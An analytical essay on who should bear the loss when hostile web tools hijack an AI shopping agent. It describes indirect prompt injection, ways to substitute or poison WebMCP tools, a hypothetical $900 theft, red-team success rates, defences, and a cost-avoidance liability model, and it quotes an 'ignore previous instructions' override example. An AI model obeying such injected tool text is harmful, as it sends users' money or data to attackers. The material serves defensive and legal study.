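# Who should bear liability when a third-party tool hijacks a user's AI agent

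## How a tool can take over an AI agent, and who is involved

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open web pages, fill a shopping basket, send messages or make payments for a user. To do any of this, it has to read text that strangers wrote, and a stranger can hijack the agent by wording that text so that the agent does what the stranger wants instead of what the user asked. When a hijacked agent spends the user's money, the thief is usually out of reach, so the loss has to fall on the user or the companies whose products the purchase passed through. Courts will mostly have to choose among them using rules that judges and lawmakers made for road accidents, defective goods and stolen bank cards.

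Consumers can already run into this problem. OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app can find and use functions that websites offer to agents, including ones that change a shopping cart. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud* (Revell, 2026) reported in September that a coalition of global banks had warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security.

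### How an agent finds and calls a tool

A language model only produces text, so it needs tools to act. A tool is a named function, such as `checkout` or `search_flights`, and whoever provides the function also provides a written description of it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model uses tools. The software around the model gives it the definitions of the available tools. The model writes a structured request to call one of them, the software carries out the request, and the result comes back as more text, which can change what the model does next. The same survey cites a count of 177,436 tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, and a growing share of them take actions.

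Many of these tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Under MCP, a company runs a server that offers tools, and an agent connects to the server. WebMCP, a proposed browser interface, applies the same idea to web pages by letting a website offer tools directly to agents. Engineers at Microsoft and Google first published the proposal in August 2025 (Walderman, Lee and colleagues, *WebMCP*, 2025). The draft specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, states that it is not a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which issues web standards. Google's Chrome browser offers WebMCP as a public trial that websites can join.

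Jones (2026), in *Designing Websites for AI Agents with WebMCP*, explains that to offer a tool to an agent, a page must give the browser the tool's name, a description in ordinary language, a list of the inputs it accepts, and the code that runs when an agent calls it. The browser makes the tool available to the agent while the page is active. When the agent calls the tool, the browser passes the inputs to the site's code and returns the result.

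In an example from Walderman and colleagues, Maya is looking for a dress to wear to a wedding. Her agent opens a shop's page and finds two tools registered there, `getDresses` and `showDresses`. It calls the first with her size, gets back a list of dresses with prices, picks out the suitable ones, and calls the second to display them. Maya never mentioned her size, but the agent took it from what it already knew about her and gave it to the shop.

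An agent can act with the user's access on a page it may never have visited before. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, site tools work within the user's signed-in session, so a tool call can have the same effect as the user's own click. It's also possible that nobody has checked the tools beforehand. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's site for web programmers, lists one limitation of WebMCP as the fact that an agent or browser can learn of a site's tools only by visiting the site.

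### Why a model does not keep instructions and data apart

The model receives the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions, the text of the page and the results of earlier calls together. In guidance for companies that build agents, Chrome for Developers (2026) explains that a language model treats all of this as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The model then computes a likely continuation of the whole sequence. Training can make the model much more likely to follow the user's request instead of a sentence in a product review, but it can't guarantee this. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, states that current models enforce no security boundary between the instructions and the data in a prompt.

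Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares this fault to one in the old American telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling the right tone. AT&T fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed commands into a form field meant for data, and programmers learned to send commands and data separately. A language model has no separate channel for commands. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* quotes an NCSC official who sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

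Tools pose a particular difficulty because an agent has to follow some instructions written by strangers. A tool's description is there to tell the agent how to use it. An honest shop might include "Call this before `checkout`" in the description of a tool that calculates the delivery cost, and a thief could use the same line to set a trap. An agent that ignored all such text would be safe from malicious instructions but unable to use the tools.

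Indirect prompt injection is the hijacking of an agent through instructions hidden in material it reads. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a case of the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security in which an intermediary uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. For example, a fraudster who cannot log in to a user's bank could hijack an agent that can.

### Three ways in

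Chrome's guidance for agent builders describes two ways a tool can take over an agent. The first is through the tool's definition. A site registers a tool and puts an instruction into its name, description or list of inputs. When the agent opens the page, the model receives the definition and may follow the instruction, even without calling the tool. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a set of slides from Microsoft, gives the example of a weather tool whose name continues with an order to ignore previous instructions and supply the user's location. A human reviewer would catch that order, but *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a study of threats to MCP, notes that attackers can write such orders in invisible characters or lookalike letters. It also notes that MCP does not tie a tool's description to a fixed version, so a server that passed an audit can behave differently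 afterwards. A directory of approved tools may therefore list tools that have changed since they were approved.

On the second route, the tool works as intended and its definition is accurate, but its output contains hostile text. Suppose an agent calls a shop's tool for reading customer reviews, and an attacker has posted a review that contains instructions to agents. The tool returns that review along with the others. Huang's example is an email tool that returns a message whose text asks for the user's password. The shop or mail service has written nothing false here, but it knows which of its outputs contain other people's words, and the agent may not. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises websites to label such tools as returning untrusted content.

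In the third case, a legitimate page loads a malicious script. Commercial web pages commonly load code from other companies, for advertising or for counting visitors. Chrome's introduction to WebMCP explains that, by default, a frame from another site embedded in a page cannot register tools there. A script that the shop loads directly into its own page can, because it runs as part of the page. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines what an attacker could do after compromising such a script. The script can remove the shop's tool and register a malicious one under the same name. It can register the name first, so that the agent finds only the malicious version. It can also leave the shop's tools alone and add another, with a description that presents it as a compulsory step.

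One of the tasks Lee and colleagues tested was an online checkout with three legitimate tools, `get_cart`, `apply_coupon` and `checkout`. All three attack methods worked, at rates that varied considerably with the model and the method. The tests used a software stand-in for Chrome's version of WebMCP and ran the agent outside a normal browser, so the attacks may succeed more or less often in a shipped product. The people drafting WebMCP know about the weakness. Minutes that W3C (2026) published in March mention an earlier design that let one script overwrite tools already registered on the page, and they record the group's agreement that nobody should be able to unregister a tool they did not register. If browsers enforce that rule, it should stop the first method, but it won't stop a script that registers its tool first.

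### The $60 kettle

A user links a bank account to a browser agent and tells it to buy a $60 kettle from a genuine online shop. The shop's page loads an advertising script from another company, and an attacker has broken into that company's systems and altered the script. The script registers a false tool named `checkout` before the shop's own code can register the real one. The agent puts the kettle in the basket with the shop's real tools and then calls `checkout`. The false tool returns a message that gives the total as $900, including a refundable deposit, and directs payment to the account of a "payment partner". The agent sends $900 to the attacker. The shop never receives an order, and no kettle arrives.

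This tool steals money rather than data, but it gets in the same way as Lee and colleagues' malicious tools. The case is awkward because everyone's conduct looks ordinary. The user picked a real shop, and the shop wrote none of the false text. The agent called a tool with the right name on the right page, and the bank received an instruction from software that its customer had connected.

### The parties and their contracts

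The table lists everyone with a part in the purchase and the contracts they would typically have.

| Party | Part in the kettle purchase | Usual contracts |
|---|---|---|
| User | Asks for the kettle and links the bank account | With the agent vendor, the browser maker and the bank; perhaps with the shop, through its website terms |
| Model developer | Trains the language model inside the agent | With the agent vendor |
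| Agent vendor | Builds the agent and sets when it must ask before paying | With the user and the model developer |
| Browser maker | Passes the page's tools to the agent | With the user, through licence terms |
| Shop (the tool-exposing site) | Offers the real tools and loads the advertising script | With the script supplier or an advertising network |
| Script supplier | Supplies the code that the attacker altered | With the shop or the network |
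| Bank | Carries out the $900 payment | With the user |
| Attacker | Alters the script and receives the money | With none of the others |

For tools that are not on a web page, a tool directory may take the browser maker's role. It lists tools that agents can connect to and has terms with the companies that submit them. One firm can also hold several of these positions. In the ChatGPT desktop app, OpenAI is the model developer, the agent vendor and the supplier of the built-in browser, so the user deals with one company where there might have been three.

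The most important gap in the table is that the shop and the agent vendor usually have no contract with each other. The agent came to the shop's page much as any visitor would, and the two companies never agreed on who should check the scripts or who pays if nobody does. The user also has no contract with the script supplier and may never have heard of it. A contract can shift a loss only between the people who made it, and the terms that software companies offer consumers tend to limit what the company owes. Where there is no contract, the loss is a matter for tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as careless injury.

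The chain of authority differs from the chain of contracts. Surapani and colleagues arrange the participants in layers, starting with the human user, followed by the company that deploys the agent, then the agent and any helper agents, and finally the tool. In their account, every action should be traceable to something the user delegated. Here the user delegated the purchase of a $60 kettle, but software acting in the user's name made a $900 transfer that nobody had delegated.

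### Hijacking, honest mistakes and misbehaviour

An agent can also make a wrong payment through an honest mistake rather than a hijacking. Huang's slides describe a shop with a tool called `finalizeCart`, which could mean "review the basket" or "complete the purchase". A user who only wants to look at the basket might find that the agent has bought everything in it. Huang asks whether the agent should be responsible for failing to infer the right meaning or the site for choosing an unclear name, and notes that this isn't really a security concern. It still raises a question of liability, but an easier one than the kettle case does, because the shop has the money and can return it.

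An agent can also misbehave without any influence from an outsider's text or code. Suppose the page contains no malicious instructions and the tools are clearly named, but the agent, asked for one kettle, orders fifteen. The user again loses $900, but the cause lies in the model or the software around it. A hijacking always involves an outsider, so each of the companies can blame the loss on a criminal, who is generally not available to be sued.

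Some cases are less clear than the kettle case. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a seller whose product material instructs agents to keep the product in view, connect it to what they know about the user, and offer help with setting it up. The seller states no false facts and gains no access to the user's data, and the user makes the final choice. Simulated users chose the seller's product more often in all 18 combinations of test environment and user model, but these users were language models, and real shoppers may be harder to persuade. An outsider is steering the agent, but the user approved the purchase and received the product, so this looks more like a salesman's hidden commission than theft.

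A bank may not have the evidence to tell these events apart. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may be able to see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Fifteen unwanted kettles and one stolen $900 can therefore look much alike to the bank. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a Google payment protocol that records what information each participant received, for use in disputes. Such a record may establish what happened, but it doesn't settle who has to pay. The article complains that it doesn't help a user whose agent has bought something the user didn't approve.

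### Two standards of liability, and a missing defendant

Tort law has two main standards of liability. Negligence makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, while strict liability applies whether or not they took reasonable care. If the user sues the shop for negligence, the two sides will dispute whether a careful shop would have vetted the advertising script or kept it off the checkout page. Under strict liability that question doesn't matter, and the user has to show only that the loss happened in a way for which the law holds the shop responsible.

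The attacker is liable under either standard, since fraud is a deliberate wrong, but collecting damages is difficult. The user would have to identify the attacker, who may well be in another country, and sue there over $900, which is less than most lawyers would charge to start a case. By then the attacker has probably moved the money. Lawyers call defendants "judgment-proof" when they can't be found or can't pay the damages. Even an arrest may not help much, because one altered script can run on many shops' pages. If it defrauds a thousand users of $900 each, their claims total $900,000, and they can collect only from whatever the attacker has not yet spent.

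Criminal law may deter some attackers, but a civil claim is unlikely to deter people who never expect to pay damages. To prevent hijackings, civil liability has to give the parties who can be found and have money to lose a reason to spend some of it on precautions.

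## What each party can do to prevent a hijacking, and how well it works

Each company in the kettle purchase had a way to stop the $900 payment. The model developer could have trained the model to distrust the message about a deposit. The agent vendor could have compared the payment with the request for a $60 kettle. The browser maker could have refused to list a `checkout` tool that didn't come from the shop, and the shop could have kept the advertising script off its checkout page. Researchers have tested several of these precautions, mostly in simulations. Some do little against this kind of theft, and others work well but make the agent much worse at its job.

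### Training models to resist hostile text

A model developer can attack its own model with hostile text, see which attacks work, and train the model to ignore them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company automated these attacks by training an attacker model through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. OpenAI fixes the weaknesses that GPT-Red finds in its models before releasing them widely. The developer does this work once per model, and every agent that runs on the model benefits.

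OpenAI reports indirect injection separately from direct injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in August. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against Terra and Luna, the other two versions of GPT-5.6. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for the newer GPT-6 Sol. It resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so nearly 3% of the indirect attacks still worked. Only the indirect figure matters to someone using an agent to buy a kettle, because the buyer isn't attacking the agent. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 with its own system card, the report on a model's testing that developers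 publish at release (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

In June, Anthropic also announced that its Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Such results are hard to compare with OpenAI's because each test uses its own attacks, and harder attacks produce a higher failure rate. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on every provider's leading models, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but no developer seems to have eliminated the problem through training.

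Gray Swan also ran a public competition in which the same pool of people attacked thirteen models from different companies, which makes the comparison fairer (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts. Each of the 41 scenarios placed an agent partway through a task, such as sorting email or fixing a program, and left one blank in the material the agent was reading, which the participant filled with hostile text. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no hint of it. The published success rates cover 37 scenarios because the organisers left out four from a preliminary round.

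Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues think that a company's training methods matter more than a model's raw ability in resisting attacks. The organisers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks, and 45% of them worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Developers can evidently do a good deal to make models resist hostile text, and an agent vendor's choice of model affects its users' risk of a hijacking.

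The 0.5% rate is an average over every attempt, including the clumsy ones. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace during the competition. At 0.5%, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance that at least one will work, and can then reuse it. When the organisers replayed successful attacks against the same GPT and Claude models, at least half worked again. The 44 replayed attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. If a thief tests an attack in private and then puts it on a web page, the risk to an agent that reads the page may be closer to one in two than to one in 200.

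The competition, however, gave attackers advantages that most thieves lack. Participants could read the whole conversation between user and agent, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. A thief on a shop's page knows less than the participants did but more than most thieves. The thief can study the page's tools in advance, because the page shows them to every agent that visits, but doesn't know what any particular user has asked for.

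### What training cannot fix

All of those attacks used text to persuade a model. The altered script in the kettle case also changes the list of tools before the model sees it. Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of attack in their June study of WebMCP, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents' tasks were the online checkout, saving an article to a knowledge base, emailing a sales report to managers, and updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and data from the task reached the attacker's server. The table gives the success rates and the share of runs in which the agent still finished the user's task.

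| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | Task finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the real tool and put a false one in its place | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Register the false tool first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Add a tool with a misleading description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Add a tool with a very long misleading description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
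| Combine a misleading description with other changes | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |

The first two attacks, which replace a tool, nearly always worked. The model receives a list with one `checkout` on it and correctly calls that one. Nothing in the list shows that another `checkout` existed or should have existed. When Lee and colleagues varied the timing of the first attack, it succeeded every time if the swap came before the agent started work, and never if it came after the agent had fetched the list. Newer models did hardly any better than the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which failed in 100% of runs under both attacks.

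The success rate of misleading descriptions varied much more, from 0% to 78% depending on the model and the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the very long description in none of its 40 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it in 72% of runs. Lee and colleagues suggest that the padding, which discussed compliance with official standards, may have made Claude less likely to follow the description. Training seems to have helped only in some cases. With the plain misleading description, the success rate fell from 75% on the older Claude model to 38% on the newer one, but rose from 72% to 78% on OpenAI's models.

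Making a model developer pay for a tool substitution that happened before its model saw the tools wouldn't lead it to train a better model, because training can't prevent the substitution. The developer could only raise its prices or press browser makers to act. Liability for attacks that use misleading text would be more useful. One developer's model resisted such an attack that fooled another's most of the time, so a developer that expects to pay for these failures can usefully spend money on making its model more resistant.

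The kettle case involves both problems. The false `checkout` gets onto the list by substitution, which no model could have prevented. But in Lee and colleagues' tests the theft was complete as soon as the agent called the tool, whereas the kettle thief still needs the agent to act on a message and send $900. Since the request was for $60, a well-trained model might refuse to pay at that point.

Lee and colleagues attribute the low completion rates for the first two attacks to the way they wrote their malicious tools. Users might notice a stalled checkout, but a real attacker who knew the shop's tools could return a convincing confirmation and let the agent carry on.

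### Giving each tool an owner

The browser maker can do more about substitution, because the browser keeps the list. Lee and colleagues tried two defences. The first recorded each tool's origin (the web address its code came from) and rejected any later tool with the same name but a different origin. The second intercepted calls to tools from outside companies and limited the data those tools could receive. With the corresponding defence on, the success rate of each of the five attacks fell to 0%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

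That result is impressive, and a handful of browser makers could introduce the change for everyone. Doing so would be harder than the test, though. Lee and colleagues enforced the rules in a simulated layer between the page and the agent, and they note that the overhead in working deployments hasn't been measured. A browser would also have to track where each script came from, as Lee and colleagues recommend, because a script that a shop loads directly runs as part of the shop's page.

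The browser would also have to know whose code is entitled to register a tool name. In the kettle case, the altered script registers `checkout` before the shop does, so a rule that rejected only later registrations would reject the shop's own tool. The shop could declare in advance which code may register its tools, but this would take some work from every shop, and mistakes would cause serious problems. Many shops let an outside company run their checkout, and a browser that rejected every outside tool would break those pages.

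Limiting the data that a tool receives protects a user's address or card number, but it would not have prevented the $900 loss, because the thief in the kettle example doesn't need any data from the agent. The damage comes from the message that the false tool sends back. A defence against that message has to examine what the agent does next.

### Checks inside the agent

The agent vendor is best placed to check whether each action matches what the user asked for, because its software has the user's request and handles every action before it happens. Chrome for Developers recommends several layers of protection in its June guidance for vendors.

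One layer of defense is to restrict the agent to sites relevant to the task. An agent shopping for a kettle has no reason to open the user's webmail, and blocking webmail stops a hostile page from making the agent forward the user's messages. The restriction causes little trouble when the task is narrow, but it would be a nuisance for someone who wants prices from twenty shops. It also fails when the attack comes from an approved site, as in the kettle case, or sends stolen data through one. VentureBeat describes an attack by PromptArmor on Anthropic's Cowork agent that sent private data out through Anthropic's own web address, which was a permitted destination.

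Another defense is to mark untrusted text so that the model treats it as data rather than instructions. A vendor can put the text between special markers, which costs little, but an attacker who guesses the closing marker can write text that appears to be outside the markers. Converting the text into a code called Base64 prevents this but makes the text about 33% longer, which raises the vendor's costs because vendors pay for models by the amount of text they process. Vendors can also run a classifier, a separate program that looks for hostile instructions and blocks any material containing them.

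A larger drawback of these methods is that the agent finishes fewer legitimate tasks, as Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured in *AgentVisor*. They used a test called AgentDojo, in which agents carry out simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading material that may contain attacks. The table shows how often agents finished their tasks when not under attack, and how often the most effective of seven hand-written attacks succeeded.

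| Defence | Tasks finished with no attack | Success of the most effective attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 45.1% |
| Repeat the user's request | 90% | 17.6% |
| Mark the untrusted text | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Block text that a classifier flags | 40% | 3.6% |

Marking the text almost eliminated the attack, but the agent finished 25 of every 40 tasks instead of 34. With the classifier it finished 16, because the program ended the task whenever the classifier raised an alarm, even a false one. Few people would keep using a shopping agent that failed more often than it succeeded. Repeating the user's request prevented more than half of the successful attacks and did not reduce the number of tasks finished in this test, so it's hard to see why a vendor would leave it out. These results depend on the particular programs and models, and a better classifier might raise fewer false alarms.

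Ying and colleagues built a defence, AgentVisor, to avoid this loss of usefulness. It uses a second model to check each action the agent proposes. This model receives the vendor's instructions, the user's request and a short record of earlier steps, but not the web page or email itself, so hostile text there can't reach it directly. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the action serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified. If an action fails, the second model gives the reason and the agent can propose one alternative. Across tests of direct and indirect injection, attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time, and the agents' usefulness fell by an average of 1.45% compared with no defence.

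Such a checker would probably have caught the kettle payment, since neither the amount nor the recipient matched the request. It would have had less to compare the payment with if the user had asked for "a good kettle" and named no price. The record of earlier steps includes a short summary of what each tool returned, so the thief's story about a deposit could conceivably have reached the checker. The agent's second proposal also goes ahead unchecked. The vendor has to pay for a second model to judge every action, although for purchases it could save money by checking only the payments.

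A more general reason for caution about these low figures is that Ying and colleagues tested attacks that people had written in advance, without knowledge of AgentVisor. Dziemian and colleagues point to earlier research in which attackers who adapted got past several defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. Low rates against a fixed set of attacks are therefore best read as a measure of how a defence performs before attackers have had time to study it.

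A spending cap doesn't depend on detecting the attack. Chrome's guidance for vendors doesn't mention one, but a vendor could set a limit in ordinary software outside the model, where hostile text can't change it. If the user asks for a $60 kettle and the agent can spend at most $80 on the errand, a $900 payment fails. A thief who guesses the limit can still take $80, so the cap reduces the loss without preventing the hijacking. It can also inconvenience the user when delivery or tax pushes a legitimate purchase over the limit, and it doesn't protect against data theft.

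Chrome for Developers also tells vendors to ask the user before important actions, but how well this works depends on how closely the user reads the question. It advises vendors to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or labels clearly state otherwise. However, whoever registers a tool also writes its labels, so an attacker can mislabel a harmful one. In a side experiment with one scenario and a tool that had an official-sounding name, Lee and colleagues found that a false "read-only" label led the three models to call the tool in 87% of runs. In another of their tests, with a different tool across all four tasks, the same label worked only 6% of the time, so its effect depends heavily on how else the tool is presented. Vendors would do better to decide for themselves which actions need approval, and to include every payment.

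### Scripts, reviews and payments

Chrome for Developers (2026) advises websites, including shops, to label tools that make bookings or transfer money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first, and to let only sites they trust use their tools. It also recommends keeping each tool description under 500 characters. An agent that enforced this limit would have rejected the 1,203-word description in Lee and colleagues' study, but not the shorter one that worked better.

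These measures take a web developer perhaps a few hours, but they mainly help honest shops communicate with honest agents, because a thief has no reason to label a false tool as one that moves money. The guidance does not cover the outside scripts that a shop loads into its own page, which is how the kettle thief got in. Negligence law determines whether following or ignoring such guidance affects a company's legal position.

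A shop can keep outside advertising and visitor-counting scripts off its payment pages, though it gives up some revenue and information. It can also have the browser compare a script with a fingerprint of the version the shop inspected, and refuse to run it if anything has changed. That would have stopped the altered script, but advertising companies update their code often, and each update would break the page until someone at the shop approved it. The easiest step is to load the shop's own code first, so that the real `checkout` is on the list before other scripts arrive. If browsers also enforce the rule that nobody may remove someone else's tool, a hostile script could no longer take over the name and would have to rely on misleading text.

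There are no figures for how well these steps prevent agent hijacking comparable to those for models and agents. It is fairly clear how the steps would work, but not how many shops would implement them correctly. A small shop may not know which scripts its page loads, because an advertising network can load code from other companies. The script supplier is better placed to protect its own systems, and doing so protects every shop that uses the script.

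A shop can screen customers' reviews and comments for hostile text before a tool passes them to agents. A classifier's false alarms do less harm there than inside an agent, because wrongly holding back a review makes one customer wait for a moderator, while wrongly blocking it inside an agent may make a purchase fail. The shop also screens each review only once, whereas every visiting agent would have to screen it again.

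The bank, last in the chain, can see that $900 is going to an account its customer has never paid before, and it can delay the payment or ask for confirmation. But it won't know about the $60 kettle unless the agent vendor tells it. A delay gives the customer time to object, but it also holds up legitimate payments to new recipients.

### From laboratory rates to real losses

Real products have had the weaknesses that these tests measure. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions extract a user's data without the user clicking anything. PromptArmor's attack on Cowork worked against a product that people could already use. Both cases show that an attack was possible, but not that any customer lost something. Chrome for Developers reports that attacks on the web are becoming more common, but gives no figures for the number of attacks or the money lost.

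Estimating losses requires knowing how often agents run into attacks, as well as how often those attacks succeed. As TechRepublic notes, OpenAI's percentages refer to attempts in its test environments, not to the probability of a breach in real use. Suppose that agents make a million purchases, that 3% of attacks succeed, and that each success costs $900. If 100 of those purchases meet an attack, thieves take $2,700. If 100,000 do, they take $2.7 million. The laboratory rate is the same in both cases, but a $50,000 precaution would be worth its price only in the second.

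The average loss also matters, but laboratory tests seldom measure it. Lee and colleagues recorded whether data reached an attacker but did not assign it a value. They also ran no study with real users, so they could not tell how many people would notice the problem and call the bank in time. In the competition, a successful attack might have marked an important email as read or planted a flaw in a program. Marking the email as read could cause no loss or a large one.

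Agent vendors are probably the best source for the missing numbers. Chrome for Developers advises them to look for attacks in their logs and in user reports. Vendors could then count how often their agents encountered hostile text and how often the agents obeyed it. Publishing these counts would help everyone else decide which precautions are worth paying for. But a defrauded user's lawyer could also cite them, so a vendor may prefer to keep them private.

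## Finding the party who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Preventing some hijackings would cost more than the losses they cause. In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, Yale law professor Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the sum of the harm from accidents and the cost of avoiding them. On this view, a rule that ended hijacking altogether could still be a bad rule if the precautions cost more than the thieves would have taken.

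Before the 1960s, economic thinking about accidents was mostly about how to compensate victims. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, credits Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase with pointing out that the law also affects how people behave before an accident. Posner, a federal judge, was one of Calabresi's sharpest critics, but he thinks Calabresi's simplifying advice to find the "cheapest cost avoider" and make that party pay deserved its influence. The cheapest cost avoider is the party who can reduce the combined cost of accidents and precautions at the lowest cost.

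### Adding precautions to losses

Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia chapter on liability rules, write the aim as a formula. Let x be the amount of care someone takes, c(x) the cost of that care, and d(x) the harm still expected despite it. The best amount of care minimizes c(x) + d(x).

Expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $900 is an expected harm of 9 cents. Spending on care should rise until one more dollar prevents only one more dollar of expected harm. An agent vendor might first check payments above $500, then all payments, then everything the agent does. Each extension costs more and catches fewer additional thefts, until the next one would cost more than the losses it prevents.

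When two parties can take care, the sum becomes c(x) + c(y) + d(x, y), where y is the second party's care. The harm now depends on both parties' care, so each party's best level of care depends on the other's. If the vendor's checks already stop most thefts, a shop can prevent few more by screening its reviews.

Schäfer and Schönenberger apply the idea of the cheapest cost avoider to accidents that any one of several parties could prevent. In a typical road accident, by contrast, both the driver and the pedestrian need to be careful. Hijacking falls between these two cases, since several companies can each prevent some of it but none can prevent all of it.

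### A million purchases

Suppose users of one agent buy from the kettle shop a million times a year. All the figures here are invented. With no precautions, thieves hijack the agent in 100 of these purchases and take $900 each time, for a yearly loss of $90,000. In every case, hostile text causes the agent to pay the wrong account, as the message about a deposit did. Each party has one precaution, which it either takes or doesn't. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998) also treats care as a yes-or-no choice, in an appendix on cases with several defendants.

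| Party | Precaution | Yearly cost | Thefts prevented | Remaining loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent vendor | Compares each payment with the user's request | $20,000 | 70% | $27,000 | $47,000 |
| Model developer | Trains the model further against hostile text | $25,000 | 40% | $54,000 | $79,000 |
| Shop | Screens reviews and checks outside scripts | $15,000 | 30% | $63,000 | $78,000 |
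| Users | Read every confirmation closely | $28,000 of their time | 20% | $72,000 | $100,000 |

Preventing a theft costs the vendor about $286 and the shop $500, so the shop isn't the cheapest cost avoider, even though its total bill is the lowest. Users spend $1,400 worth of time to prevent a $900 theft, so on these figures they would do better to lose the money occasionally than to read every confirmation.

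Vendor care alone is the cheapest of the sixteen possible combinations of precautions. The vendor's check lets 30 of the 100 thefts through. If the shop also takes care, it stops 30% of those, leaving 21. The two precautions cost $35,000 and the remaining thefts cost $18,900, for a total of $53,900, which is $6,900 more than with the vendor alone. Pairing the vendor with the developer instead brings the total to $61,200. If all four parties take care, the total is $97,072, which is more than the $90,000 lost if nobody does anything.

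This result assumes that the effects multiply, meaning that the shop is as likely to stop a theft that gets past the vendor as any other theft. If the shop instead stopped exactly the 30 thefts that the vendor misses, together they would prevent the whole loss for $35,000, and both should take care. Nobody has published figures showing how much the precautions of real vendors and shops overlap.

Now suppose that the law puts the whole loss on one party, and that the others, who owe nothing, spend nothing. A liable vendor spends $20,000 to avoid paying out $63,000, and the total is $47,000. A liable shop spends $15,000 to save $27,000, so it takes care too, but the total is $78,000. A liable developer spends $25,000 to save $36,000, for a total of $79,000. Users who bear the loss themselves could save only $18,000 by spending $28,000, so they take no care and the total stays at $90,000. Leaving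 the loss with users therefore costs $43,000 a year more than putting it on the vendor, even though the same thieves are at work in both cases. (The thief still has the stolen money, of course, but the example gives the thief's gain no weight.)

The argument so far assumes that the liable party pays for every theft. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that a strictly liable party takes too little care when it expects to pay for only some of the harm, for example because few victims sue. If only 30 of every 100 hijacked users make a claim, the $20,000 check saves the vendor just $18,900 in payments, so the vendor won't run it. Their remedy is to divide the damages by the share of victims who recover, which would give each successful claimant $3,000 for a $900 theft. A cheap and simple claims process would give the vendor the same incentive without the windfall.

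### How often people should use an agent

Even with the vendor's check, thieves succeed 30 times in a million purchases, so they would succeed about 60 times in two million. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separates the care people take from their "activity level", which is how much they do the risky thing. A driver who is careful on every trip still causes more accidents by making more trips.

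In Shavell's model of a market, the welfare that a product creates is

W = b(y) − y·c(x) − y·l(x)

Here y is the quantity customers buy, b(y) is the benefit they get from it, c(x) is the cost of producing one unit with care x, and l(x) is the expected accident loss per unit. The right level of care minimises c(x) + l(x). The right quantity is where the last unit's benefit to the customer equals that sum.

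The vendor's check costs 2 cents a purchase and leaves an expected loss of 2.7 cents. Ignoring the agent's other running costs, a competitive vendor under strict liability would charge 4.7 cents to cover both. Someone who gains less than that from delegating the purchase would buy the kettle themselves, which is the right outcome. Under a negligence rule, a vendor that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the remaining thefts, so it charges 2 cents and the user bears the other 2.7. Users who know the risk will delegate as many purchases as they would under strict liability, but users who think the risk is zero will delegate too many.

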